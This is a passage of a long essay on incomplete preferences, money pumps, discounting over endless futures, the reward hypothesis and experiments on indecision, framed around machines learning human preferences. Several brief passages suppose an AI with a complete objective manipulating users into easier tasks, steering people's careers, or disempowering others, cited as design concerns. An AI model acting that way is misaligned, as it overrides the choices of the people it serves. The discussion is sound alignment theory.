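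Incomplete preferences can still give firm guidance about gambles. Suppose one ticket gives Harriet the improved law job if a coin lands heads and an equally improved music job if tails. Another gives her the ordinary music job on heads and the ordinary law job on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, she has no preference between the two jobs she could get. Yet the first ticket offers the same chances of law and music, each with £500 more, which favours choosing it.

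Suppose the improved music job scores 52 on the income function and 92 on the playing function. The first ticket then has a higher expected utility than the other on both functions, 67 against 65 for income and 62 against 60 for playing, so Harriet prefers it. The philosopher Caspar Hare, who devised this kind of case, also argues for taking the improvement. Francis and Gustafsson's *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* discusses the two principles involved. One requires a person to prefer a gamble that gives her the same chances of outcomes she prefers. The other permits her to choose any gamble that is certain not to bring an outcome she ranks lower than what the alternative would have brought.

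Harriet's beliefs, as well as her tastes, may be incomplete. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) drops completeness from a theory that, like Savage's, uses people's own probabilities. The resulting theory represents preferences with a set of expected utilities, in which the value of an outcome may depend on the state of the world. If Harriet doesn't rank two futures, the reason could therefore be doubt about what will happen, an unresolved conflict between her values, or both.

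### The money pump

Some philosophers hold that a rational person would rank every pair of outcomes, because unranked pairs would let others take her money. Johan Gustafsson makes the fullest case for this in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). A money pump is a series of trades in which someone pays for a thing she could have kept for free, even though she knew all the offers in advance.

The simplest money pump against incomplete preferences has two trades. Harriet holds a contract for the law job. A dealer offers to swap it for the music contract, and she may accept, since she does not rank law above music. The dealer then offers to swap it back for a fee of £100. She does not rank music above law minus £100 either, so she may accept again. If she makes both trades, she ends up with the contract she started with and £100 less.

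The dealer cannot count on this, because Harriet may equally well stop at music. Gustafsson therefore looks for the mistake in her choices. He assumes that paying for what one could have kept is irrational, and that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice if the person's preferences and beliefs are rational. He argues that the second trade can't be that choice, because by then the free law contract is gone and she is choosing between two options she doesn't rank.

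This step relies on a principle Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, on which only the options still open to a person matter to what she should choose. So the mistake must be the first trade. Gustafsson adds that the rationality of a choice cannot depend on what the person later happens to do, so the first trade was irrational even if Harriet would have stopped at music. He derives a rule of precaution that a person should not give up an option for a later choice between a worse version of it and something she doesn't prefer to it.

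The rule protects Harriet from the two-trade pump but exposes her to another, in which she pays at the first step. Suppose she holds the law contract and knows she will get up to four offers. The series ends if she accepts one, and she keeps the contract for free if she refuses all four.

| Offer | Result if she accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | Law, minus £100 |
| 2 | Law, minus £200 |
| 3 | Music |
| 4 | Music, minus £100 |

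We work backwards from the last offer, where she would choose between music minus £100 and law. She doesn't rank these two options, so she might choose either. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with music minus £100, and could not get her anything she prefers to music. As a precaution, she should accept music at the third offer.

At the second offer, she would be choosing between law minus £200 and the music job she expects to accept next, and again she might choose either. So refusing the first offer could leave her with law minus £200, and could not lead to anything she prefers to law minus £100. If she follows precaution, she accepts the first offer and pays £100 for a contract she already holds, although she could have kept it by refusing all four offers.

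### Remembering what one turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a simple rule for Harriet, which is that she never choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. In the two-trade pump, she gave up law for music, so she will not accept law minus £100. In the longer series, if she refuses music at the third offer, she will not accept music minus £100 at the fourth. She knows this in advance, so she has no reason to pay at the first offer. She ends up with law or music and loses no money.

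In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) develops this into a formal rule for choosing among whole plans. The rule excludes plans that were worse than another plan the person could have followed. It builds on a choice rule from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, where Bradley (2015) argues that rationality requires neither completeness nor transitivity. Petersen sets out conditions under which someone with incomplete preferences avoids foreseeable losses. He also distinguishes escaping a forced loss from the stronger result of never accepting a sure loss or passing up a sure gain.

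Gustafsson has good reason to stipulate that an unranked pair stays unranked after some small worsening of at least one option, since otherwise we couldn't distinguish it from indifference. He then assumes that if the pair stays unranked after a worsening of one option, it also does so after some worsening of the other. This is plausible for law and music, where Harriet remains undecided whichever job carries a £100 fee.

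Gustafsson is also right that Harriet has done something wrong if she pays £100 to get back a contract she held a few minutes earlier, when her preferences haven't changed. Chang disagrees when the choices are spread over a lifetime. She thinks a person may rationally choose interior design over banking and later take a banking job without the bonus she could once have had, and that such losses come with the freedom to change direction. That is convincing for someone who has committed herself to a new life, but Gustafsson's money pump assumes that preferences stay the same.

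The critics can also accept that an irrational series contains an irrational choice. They say that choice was the second trade, so the dispute is about Separability. Gustafsson thinks the lost law contract is a sunk cost by then and should no longer affect Harriet's decision. Honouring a sunk cost is normally a mistake because it makes people take something they prefer less, as when they sit through a bad film because they paid for it. Thornley's policy never makes Harriet take something she prefers less if her preferences are transitive. If it excludes an option because she gave up something better, it also excludes anything she ranks below that option, since that is also worse than what she gave up.

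Broome offers a reason why past choices matter. When Harriet chose law over music, she also decided against any worse version of music. She may change her mind later, but her position is puzzling if she endorses both the old decision and the new one at the same time.

The critics therefore have the stronger argument on Separability. Gustafsson himself notes that his view has a puzzling consequence, since Harriet must refuse the first trade even if she is certain she would stop at music. He thinks an objection based on that certainty would succeed only if we gave up Separability. For someone who already doubts Separability, the puzzling consequence is another reason to doubt it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, likewise conclude that the replies by Thornley and Petersen strongly challenge the principle.

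The policy has drawbacks, though. Harriet has to remember what she has turned down, and two people with the same preferences and the same options may have to choose differently because their histories differ. It also needs an exception for bad luck. If she gives up law for music and the orchestra goes bankrupt, every job still open to her may be worse than the one she gave up, and she should then take the best of them.

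The larger problem is that Harriet's preferences gradually come to look complete. Once she has given up law, she will always choose music over law minus £100, as if she ranked it higher. As she refuses more options, her choices between more pairs become fixed, until they may all fit a single utility function. People who discuss Petersen's proposal call this narrowing trammelling. One commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that choosing among whole plans merely moves all the trammelling to the beginning. A machine that watched Harriet trade for long enough could therefore infer a complete ranking that depends on the order in which she received the offers.

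Even a successful money pump would show only that people ought to have complete preferences. Russell claims that they do have them, and people often fall short of rational ideals. Writers on AI safety have often used money pumps to predict that a sufficiently advanced machine will have complete preferences, because it would otherwise lose resources. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley mainly argues against this prediction. He points out that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, since they depend on substantive assumptions about how an agent chooses, and a machine that followed his policy would violate one of them.

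### Populations that resist ranking

Another argument against complete objectives comes from population ethics, the study of how good it is for different numbers of people to exist at different levels of welfare. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018), Peter Eckersley applied several theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius to AI. The simplest theorem can be explained using four populations.

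| Population | People and their welfare |
|---|---|
| A | A group of people, all at 100 |
| B | As many people as in A, all at 101, and a much larger group at 1 |
| C | As many people as in B, all at 2 |
| D | As many people as in C, all at 3 |

Many people would agree that making everyone better off and adding lives worth living doesn't make things worse, so B is at least as good as A. They would also agree that equality at a slightly higher level can make up for the losses of a small elite, so C is at least as good as B if the larger group is large enough. D is better than C because everyone in it is better off. Finally, some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living. If A is that population and 3 counts as barely worth living, A is at least as good as D. Together, these judgements imply that D is better than itself.

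No complete and transitive ranking can satisfy all four judgements. Eckersley argues that learning the ranking from people would not help, because their choices between pairs of outcomes will reflect the same conflict. He proposes two kinds of objective that do not always give a definite answer.

One is a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs unranked. Eckersley proves that it must leave at least two of the four comparisons in the circle unranked. If only A and D were unranked, the other three judgements would still put D above A by transitivity.

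The other kind of objective assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one judgement has a 25 per cent or higher probability of being violated. For a circle with *n* + 1 steps, this lower bound is 1/(*n* + 1). A machine with this kind of objective could act when one option is likely enough to be best and otherwise ask for supervision.

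The theorems concern how good populations are, so they don't show that Harriet's preferences are incomplete. She could make hers complete by rejecting one of the judgements, as some philosophers do when they accept that a huge population of barely worthwhile lives could be best. Eckersley's argument is stronger as advice to designers. He thinks it would be irresponsible to build one such choice into a powerful system while people disagree about which judgement to reject. He also conjectures, without proof, that machines with uncertain objectives will be less likely to disempower others.

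His two proposals lead to different behaviour. Suppose a machine gives equal probability to Harriet's income function and her playing function, and maximises expected utility. It values law at 55 and music at 70, so it steers her towards music. If it gives the income function a probability of 70 per cent, it steers her towards law. The machine can still rank every pair while uncertain which complete ranking is hers. A machine that steers her only when both functions agree would leave the choice to her.

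Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give this as a reason to let machines have incomplete preferences. A system with a complete ranking might reliably push people into particular careers or forms of society before they had formed a preference. Following later work by Thornley, they also suggest that a general-purpose assistant could rank outcomes completely within each task but leave different sequences of tasks unranked. The assistant would then try to do each task well but have no reason to manipulate its user into setting an easier one. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems.

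## Arguments and theorems on preferences over an endless future

Nearly all of an endless future comes after Harriet's death. If she could have preferences only about what she will experience, they would not extend past her death, and the claim that they reach arbitrarily far ahead would be false.

### Wanting things one will never see

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to be cured. They never meet again, and Parfit never finds out that the stranger later recovers.

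Parfit objects to the theory of well-being that says the best life for a person is the one that best fulfils all his desires. The theory implies that the stranger's cure made Parfit's life go better, which is hard to believe. But the objection works only if Parfit wanted the stranger to recover and got what he wanted. So a person can have a preference about something he will never hear of, whether or not its fulfilment is good for him.

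Wishes about what happens after death are similar. Suppose Harriet turns down a builder's offer for her meadow and leaves the land to a charity because she wants orchids to grow there in 2150. Giving up the money is as good a sign of a preference as anything she does for next week. Whether she is harmed if the charity later builds on the meadow is a separate question. Parfit argues that people who think fulfilled desires make a life better should accept that events after someone's death can benefit or harm that person.

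Russell's proposal depends only on what people prefer, so his machine should protect the orchids even if they do nothing for Harriet. A designer who told a machine to promote people's well-being instead would have to answer Parfit's question first.

Harriet can also prefer that nobody be enslaved in the year 3000, the year 30,000, or any later year. But to rank endless futures, she also has to weigh gains in some years against losses in others, across infinitely many years. Economists usually simplify the problem by giving each year a number for how good the person thinks it is, so that a future becomes an endless list of numbers. It is doubtful that Harriet could score a year of Confluence, but the theorems show what would still be difficult if she could.

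### How impatience follows from Koopmans's conditions

An impatient person prefers to have good things sooner. The economist Tjalling Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, did not assume that people are impatient. He showed that a few simple conditions on preferences over an endless future imply it, at least for broad classes of futures. With a further independence condition, they lead to a formula that economists now use everywhere. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, corrected some technical faults in his work and restated the conditions, which are roughly these:

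- Harriet's ranking is complete and transitive.
- What happens this year makes a difference to at least one comparison.
- Her preferences are stationary, so dropping a first year that two futures share leaves their order unchanged.
- How she trades off this year against next year does not depend on what comes later.
- Small changes do not make her ranking jump, every future is exactly as good as some constant future in which all years are alike, and years that are far enough away do not overturn a preference.

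Anyone who meets these conditions ranks futures by their discounted sum:

*u*(*x*₁) + *d* × *u*(*x*₂) + *d*² × *u*(*x*₃) + …

Here *x*₁ is what happens this year, *x*₂ what happens next year, and so on. The function *u* measures how good a year is, and the discount factor *d* is a number between 0 and 1.

Stationarity is why the weights on successive years are powers of *d*. If moving everything forward by a year changes no preferences, each year must count for the same fraction of the year before. This would still allow the fraction to be 1, so that all years count equally, but the requirement that every future have an equally good constant one rules that out.

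Suppose a future is worth 0 this year and 10 in every later year. Someone who counts all years equally ranks it below 10 every year, since she loses 10 now. But she ranks it above 9.99 every year, because the extra 0.01 a year adds up to more than the initial loss after a thousand years and keeps growing. The same is true for every other constant level below 10, so no constant future is exactly as good. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant 9.9 every year is exactly as good.

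At that factor, an event 500 years away has a weight of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, so it would have to be about 152 times as good as an event today to count for as much. All the years from then on together count for about two-thirds of the present year. The result is very sensitive to the factor. At 0.999 the weight after 500 years is 0.61, and at 0.95 it is about seven trillionths. Uncertainty about the factor also changes the calculation. Harriet's horizon is unlimited in the sense that no date has zero weight, but at 0.99 almost nothing beyond the year 3000 could affect her decisions.

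A patient person can avoid Koopmans's conclusion by rejecting one of his conditions. According to Bleichrodt and colleagues, stationarity fares worst in experiments, and its failures have led economists to try other forms of discounting. Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden, in *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*, single out the condition on trade-offs between the first two years as ethically questionable. This criticism is plausible, because Harriet might accept a poorer year now to improve the next one if everyone after that will be poor, but refuse if everyone after that will be rich. Adding risk does not remove the impatience, since Epstein (1983) extended Koopmans's conditions to gambles and obtained stronger results about impatience.

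Even an impatient person's preferences may be incomplete. Suppose each year is 2 per cent more valuable than the last. With a discount factor of 0.99, each year then adds slightly more to the sum than the year before, so the total is infinite, and the formula cannot rank two such futures. Koopmans required a ranking of all futures, which unintentionally put a limit on how good a year can be. Savage's theory of decisions has a similar consequence. Bleichrodt and colleagues avoid the limit by leaving out futures without a finite sum. Under these conditions, Harriet can rank every endless future only if there is a limit to how good or bad a year can be for her.

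### Equal concern for every date

Some philosophers and economists reject impatience on principle. Henry Sidgwick thought that when a person is happy makes no difference to the value of that happiness from a universal point of view. Frank Ramsey wrote that discounting later enjoyments arises "merely from the weakness of the imagination". Most of the theorems about treating all times equally concern fairness between generations, but Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, notes that the same mathematics describes a single, perfectly patient person.

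The ideal sounds simple, but it can conflict with wanting each year to go well. Let 1 stand for a good year and 0 for a bad one, and compare two futures:

- Alternation: 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …
- Head Start: 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

Head Start differs from Alternation only in that year 2 is good instead of bad. Harriet should prefer it if she accepts the Pareto principle, which ranks one future above another when it is at least as good in every year and better in some year. But we can also turn Alternation into Head Start by rearranging its years, without adding or removing any. Good year 1 stays put, good year 3 moves to year 2, good year 5 to year 3, good year 7 to year 5 and so on, while every bad year moves two years later. If the order of the years makes no difference to Harriet, she should be indifferent between the two futures, but under the Pareto principle she should prefer Head Start.

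To keep the Pareto principle, Harriet has to limit the rearrangements she is indifferent to. This one is unusual because some years never return to their place, however often we repeat it. The bad year 2 moves to year 4, then to year 6, and so on. Swapping each odd year with the next one is less troublesome, since a second swap restores the original order. *Ordering infinite utility streams* (Lauwers, 2009) studies how large a collection of rearrangements can be while remaining compatible with the Pareto principle. The best-known theorems make a much weaker assumption, that she is indifferent when a finite number of years change places.

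The economist Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no complete, transitive and continuous ranking can satisfy both the Pareto principle and even this modest kind of equal concern. Continuity here means that if futures exactly as good as X come as close as we like to Y in all years at once, then Y is also exactly as good as X.

We can see the conflict in a future whose first year is worth 0 and whose later years take every fractional value from 0 to 1, in some order. We raise the first year to 1, then lower the year that was worth 1 to 0.99, the year that was worth 0.99 to 0.98, and so on, until the year that was worth 0.01 drops to 0. This only rearranges the values of 101 years, so Harriet is indifferent to the change. The first year has gained a full point, and no other year has lost more than 0.01. With smaller steps, we can make the losses as small as we like. By continuity, she must be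 indifferent between the original future and one in which the first year rises from 0 to 1 and no other year loses anything. But by the Pareto principle, she prefers the second future.

Giving up continuity does not make a utility function possible. In 2003, the economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no assignment of ordinary numbers, continuous or not, can represent a ranking that satisfies both the Pareto principle and this modest equal concern.

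Roughly, the number line doesn't have enough room for such a ranking. Suppose each year is labelled with a different fraction between 0 and 1, and every fraction is used. For every point *p* between 0 and 1, let Future *p* be good in the years whose labels are below *p* and bad in the rest. Turning one of its bad years into a good one gives an improved version, which must have a higher number than Future *p*. The improved version still ranks below Future *q* for every *q* above *p*, because Future *q* has infinitely many more good years than Future *p* and Harriet doesn't mind where the one extra good year falls. Each point therefore needs its own gap on the number line, and the gaps cannot overlap. Since every gap contains a fraction, there would have to be at least as many fractions as points between 0 and 1, but there are fewer.

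Russell defines human objectives as preferences among lotteries over complete futures. If Harriet's preferences satisfied von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, she would have a utility function that assigned a number to every future. Basu and Mitra's theorem shows that she cannot have one if she accepts the Pareto principle and cares equally about all dates. Her preferences must then violate at least one of the four conditions, and the violation doesn't have to come from confusion or lack of thought.

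### Complete rankings that nobody can write down

Harriet might rank every pair of futures without assigning them numbers. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete, transitive rankings satisfy the Pareto principle and are indifferent to finite rearrangements. As Zame explains, the proof starts with an incomplete ranking that places X above Y if we can rearrange finitely many years of X so that it is at least as good as Y in every year and better in some year. This ranking leaves almost all pairs unranked. Svensson then uses a general theorem that any such ranking can be extended to a complete one.

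That theorem relies on the axiom of choice. The axiom says that, given any collection of non-empty sets, there is a way to pick one member from each, even if no rule tells us which to pick. Most mathematicians accept it, but a proof that uses it this way doesn't tell us what the ranking is. Zame proved that we cannot do better:

- If we generate two futures by drawing the value of every year at random, there is no such thing as the probability that the ranking puts one at least as high as the other. In mathematical terms, the ranking is not measurable.
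- The usual axioms of set theory don't imply that such a ranking exists if we replace the axiom of choice with the weaker version that suffices for almost all of economics.
- Even with the full axiom, nobody can explicitly define a ranking and prove that it has the required properties.

*Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers, 2009) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, which holds even if each year can only be good or bad. A ranking that respects finite rearrangements and a version of the Pareto principle either leaves some pairs of futures unranked or has no explicit description. Hermann Weyl compared proving that something exists without constructing it to announcing a treasure without giving its location. Lauwers applies this comparison to such rankings and adds that nobody will ever find the treasure.

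Zame also claimed that these rankings would be almost useless because they would rank nearly all pairs of futures as equal. Greinecker and Nielsen refute this with a counterexample in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, a correction that shares its title with Zame's paper. They show that there is a complete ranking that puts almost every pair in strict order. Nobody could consult such a ranking, however. Zame's mistake concerned the sizes of non-measurable sets and does not affect the other results.

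One of Lauwers's constructions shows where the missing information would have to come from. It compares Alternation with its mirror image 0, 1, 0, 1, … by keeping a running total of good years for each. Alternation is one ahead after every odd year, and the two are level after every even year. Harriet is therefore indifferent if the even years are decisive and prefers Alternation if the odd years are. To rank every pair this way, she needs a free ultrafilter, which settles, for every set of years, whether that set or the years outside it are decisive. Nobody can describe one explicitly, and it is hard to believe that Harriet's attitudes, which have to fit in a finite brain, determine one.

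Zame's result also rules out a program that ranks all endless futures in the required way. A program is an explicit description, and any ranking it could compute by reading two lists of years would be measurable.

Explicit rules exist if we accept that they leave some pairs of futures unranked. The overtaking rule puts X above Y if X's lead in the running total eventually stays above some fixed positive amount. It puts Head Start above Alternation, because Head Start is one good year ahead from year 2 onwards. It also puts Towns above Camps if Harriet scores each year in Towns higher than the same year in Camps by at least some fixed margin. It leaves Alternation and its mirror image unranked. A rule based on long-run averages leaves more pairs unranked. It cannot rank Head Start above Alternation, because one extra good year doesn't change an average over endless time.

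The impossibility results apply to rankings of every possible list of numbers, and most such lists have no pattern and no finite description. If Harriet considered only futures that eventually settle into a repeating cycle, a machine could give her a complete ranking. It would compare the futures' average value per year and, if those were equal, one future's average lead over the other in running total once that lead began to repeat. This ranking satisfies the Pareto principle and doesn't change when finitely many years are reordered. Someone designing a machine could avoid the impossibility results this way, but it doesn't give Harriet preferences over every complete future.

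### When preferences amount to a sum of rewards

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to maximise the total of a numerical signal called reward. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the field, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of such a signal. If this is true of people's goals, a machine could learn their preferences by learning what reward they attach to each event. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what the hypothesis requires.

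"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" begins with preferences among lotteries over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. Four of its five conditions are von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. These four yield a utility for each history, and we can define the reward of an event as the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. But that reward may depend on everything that happened before. For the reward to depend only on the latest event, preferences must also satisfy a fifth condition, called temporal γ-indifference.

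The fifth condition is that putting the same event in front of two histories must multiply the difference in their values by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on the event. Suppose the histories are worth 10 and 4, and the event is a day's fishing with a reward of 2 and a factor of 0.9. With the fishing first, the histories are worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 and 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6, so the difference falls from 6 to 5.4. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five conditions exactly when we can calculate the value of every history in this way.

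Unlike Koopmans's discount factor, this factor can be 1 for every event, which means no discounting. Bowling and colleagues can allow this because their conditions apply only to finite histories. To compare two ways of acting that go on forever, they look at the results after each number of steps. One is at least as good as the other if, from some step onwards, its results so far are always at least as good.

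Gaps can return here. Suppose one plan leads to yearly values of 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, … and another to 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, …, with no discounting. The plans alternate in having the higher running total, switching every two years forever, so neither ever becomes permanently at least as good as the other. Harriet can rank the two futures up to any given date and still have no ranking of them as wholes. With any constant discount factor below 1, the plan that starts with a good year would rank higher.

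People may break several of the five conditions. Completeness fails if Harriet has no ranking between law and music, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the reward hypothesis excludes incomparable or incommensurable goals. Bowling and colleagues answer a related worry, that human behaviour is irrational, by separating a person's goals from how she pursues them. That answer covers someone who miscalculates, but not someone who has no ranking.

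Independence fails for people who set a limit on risk. Suppose Harriet wants the fastest taxi ride whose risk of an accident is at most 1 per cent. She prefers a slow route with a risk of 0.5 per cent to a fast one with a risk of 1.5 per cent. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether she travels, and staying at home carries no risk. The overall risks fall to 0.25 and 0.75 per cent, both within her limit, so she prefers the fast route, a reversal that independence forbids. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with such constraints can also violate continuity.

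The fifth condition fails when the value of an event depends on what came before. Russell, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, mentions that smelling a rose might be rewarding, but not 100 times in a row. David Abel and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some tasks cannot be captured by any reward that ignores the past. In one of their examples, the task is to act differently in each of two situations, no matter which action goes with which. Harriet has a similar goal if she wants to spend Christmas with whichever sister she did not visit last year.

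Designers can often repair this kind of failure by adding the relevant past to the description of the present, such as the number of roses smelled or the sister visited last. For promises, gratitude and grudges, they would have to add much more. If the description includes the whole history, the fifth condition no longer restricts Harriet's preferences, and calling them a sum of rewards means only that she has a utility function. Adding to the description doesn't repair a failure of completeness, because a fuller description of law and music doesn't create a ranking between them.

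### What one person can have together

If Harriet accepts the Pareto principle, she can have any three of the following but not all four: an unlimited horizon, equal concern for all dates, completeness, and a ranking that a machine could compute.

| What she gives up | A ranking that keeps the other three |
|---|---|
| Equal concern for all dates | The discounted sum, with a limit on how good or bad a year can be |
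| Completeness | The overtaking rule |
| A ranking a machine could compute | One of the rankings Svensson proved to exist |
| An unlimited horizon | The plain total up to a fixed date |

A machine can rank any two futures whose discounted sums differ, because distant years barely affect the sums. If each year is worth between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, everything after the first 2,000 years changes a sum by less than a millionth. If the two sums are exactly equal, the machine could read forever without confirming the tie. It can apply the overtaking rule only if it knows enough about the pattern of the two futures to tell which one will stay ahead.

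Harriet can avoid the choice if she considers only futures that end, without setting a latest possible date. She can then add up the years of any such future with equal weight. Her ranking is complete, a machine can compute it, and it reaches arbitrarily far ahead. If she thinks each year has a 1 per cent chance of being the last, she will act like someone with a discount factor of 0.99, although she doesn't care less about later years.

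This solution has problems of its own. Harriet must decide what a year that never comes is worth, which brings back the disputes of population ethics. Some gambles also have no finite expected total. For example, a gamble might offer a half chance of two good years, a quarter chance of four, an eighth chance of eight and so on without end. Each step adds one expected year, so the total is infinite. Still, Russell's phrase "arbitrarily far into the future" can be true of a person who cares equally about all dates, provided that the phrase excludes futures that never end.

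The choice also affects what a machine learns. Suppose Harriet cares equally about all dates and gives up something worth 100 to her today so that her meadow will still have orchids in 500 years, which she values at 1,000. A machine that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 calculates that the orchids are worth only 6.6 to her now. It must conclude either that she made a mistake or that she values the orchids at least fifteen times as much as she really does. Its assumption about discounting is the same kind of misspecification as in the paperclip example.

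## Laboratory experiments on completeness and consistency

Only experiments can show how many people are as undecided as Harriet is between law and music. The standard experiment can't show this, because it makes every subject choose. If Harriet chose between options she doesn't rank by following a habit, such as taking the higher salary, her answers would look like a complete ranking, while choices made on a whim would look like mistakes.

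If subjects can answer "I don't know", the experimenter has to decide how to reward those who do. Economists want subjects to do better by answering truthfully, but someone with no ranking hasn't named anything the experimenter could give her. Experimenters have tried letting subjects abstain, postpone the choice for a small fee, or leave it to chance. With each method, something else can be mistaken for a missing ranking.

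### Saying "I don't know"

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, recruited 639 people online to compare gambles on whether Merriam-Webster's word of the day three days later would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise, and another paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise. Subjects compared each of these with 25 gambles. They could rank one above the other, rank them equally, or say they didn't know.

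Nielsen and Rigotti used the answers to estimate each subject's tastes, predicted which of two further gambles she would prefer, and paid her according to that gamble. They left the "don't know" answers out of the estimate, so a subject had a reason to abstain when her answer would have been misleading. Every subject received $5, and one in ten also received a bonus based on her decisions.

Thirty-nine per cent of subjects said "I don't know" at least once, but only about 3 per cent of all comparisons got that answer. Those who used the option did so an average of 3.3 times in 50 comparisons. Subjects didn't seem to confuse not knowing with indifference. When both gambles were the same, 93 per cent ranked them equal and fewer than 1 per cent said they didn't know.

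A subject might hesitate because she doesn't know how often the word is a verb. To test this, Nielsen and Rigotti told about 300 new subjects the exact probability, and 37 per cent still said "I don't know" at least once. Most of the indecision therefore seems to concern how much risk people want to take. Indecision was more common when the gambles were very different from each other. In another version, which hid some payoffs and wrote others as algebra, 76 per cent of subjects chose "I don't know", although some of that increase must come from the arithmetic.

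The original subjects also answered the same questions without being able to choose indifference or "I don't know", and they reversed 14 per cent of their strict rankings. Since 95 per cent of them reversed at least one, Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that up to 98 per cent have incomplete preferences, often without knowing it. But this figure is much weaker evidence than it seems, because a typical subject gave about 45 strict rankings. If carelessness gave each ranking a 5 per cent chance of being reversed, about 90 per cent of subjects would reverse at least one.

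A better argument for incomplete preferences is that people tended to reverse their rankings on the same comparisons where others said "I don't know", with a correlation of about 0.8. But people with complete preferences could also respond in both ways when two gambles are nearly equal in value.

Estimates of indecision also depend heavily on the method. Nielsen and Rigotti describe experiments from the 1980s in which the experimenter chose for anyone who said "I don't know", and about 10 per cent of subjects showed indecision. In a 2015 experiment by Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer, 87 per cent said they were unsure at some point. Their pay depended only on a best estimate that they also had to give, so they had no financial reason to report their doubts accurately.

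### Paying to put off a choice

*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with real goods at the University of St Andrews. Subjects saw 26 menus of two to five headsets with similar prices but different features. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now".

At the end, the experimenters drew one menu for each subject and asked her to choose from it again. One subject in four won the headset she chose. Winners started with £7 or £8, depending on the experiment. They lost £1 or 50p if they had deferred at that menu, and £4 or £6 if they had chosen one headset and then switched. Deferring was therefore cheaper than switching, but a subject who already had a ranking had little reason to pay to defer.

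After exclusions, 54 of the 154 subjects who could defer (35 per cent) did so at least once. Those 54 deferred at nearly half of their menus, or about one menu in six across all 154 subjects. Costa-Gomes and colleagues then compared two models. In one, the subject has a complete ranking and always takes the best headset. In the other, her ranking may have gaps, and she defers unless one headset ranks above all the others on the menu. The second model fitted better for 81 per cent of those who deferred, but the first is easy to beat for these subjects because it predicts no deferrals. The second model fitted perfectly for only 30 per cent of them.

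Subjects who could defer were also more consistent when they did choose. Some 71 per cent of them never contradicted themselves, compared with 57 per cent of those who had to choose every time. Part of the gap arises because subjects who defer have fewer chances to contradict themselves. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by comparing subjects with simulated random choosers, the gap shrank from 14 percentage points to about 4.

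Deferral can have other causes. In the first experiment, subjects knew they could try the headsets before their final choice, so some may have paid for information. That can't be the whole explanation, because subjects deferred about as often in the second experiment, where they learned nothing new. A more serious worry is that 58 subjects in the first experiment deferred even when the menu contained only one headset. They had nothing to compare, so they must have misunderstood the task or had another motive. The experimenters excluded them, but couldn't identify similar subjects in the second experiment because it had no one-headset menus.

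### Leaving the choice to chance

Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, offered subjects a bet with known odds and a bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn whose contents they didn't know. The first bet's odds varied from question to question. Subjects could pick either bet or let a random device decide.

This is a laboratory version of the small-improvement argument. Someone who maximises expected utility would be indifferent at no more than one level of the known odds, but about half of the subjects used the device more than once.

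However, some people may choose the device because they want a mixture of the two bets, which protects them against an unfavourable urn. A complete ranking can place this mixture above either bet. Cettolin and Riedl therefore ran a second experiment with a small charge for using the device. They reasoned that someone who values the mixture should pay for it, while someone who lacks a ranking has no reason to. Of the people who had repeatedly left the choice to chance, about half behaved as incomplete preferences would predict and about a third as if they wanted the mixture. The behaviour of the rest fitted both explanations. If these shares carry over to the first experiment, about a quarter of all its subjects had incomplete preferences. The test is imperfect, because an undecided person might pay to avoid deciding, and someone who only slightly prefers the mixture might find the charge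 too high.

*Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) reports an experiment that does not rely on a charge. The 218 subjects saw pictures of two shapes and could bet on the left or the right one being larger, or mix the two bets in any proportion. A correct bet won a fixed prize. Subjects also stated the chance of winning the prize that they valued as much as each bet, and they could give a range, such as 45 to 55 per cent. The experimenters then drew a ticket with a random chance of winning the prize. Subjects got the ticket if its chance was above their range and the bet if it was below. If it fell inside the range, a fair coin decided between the two.

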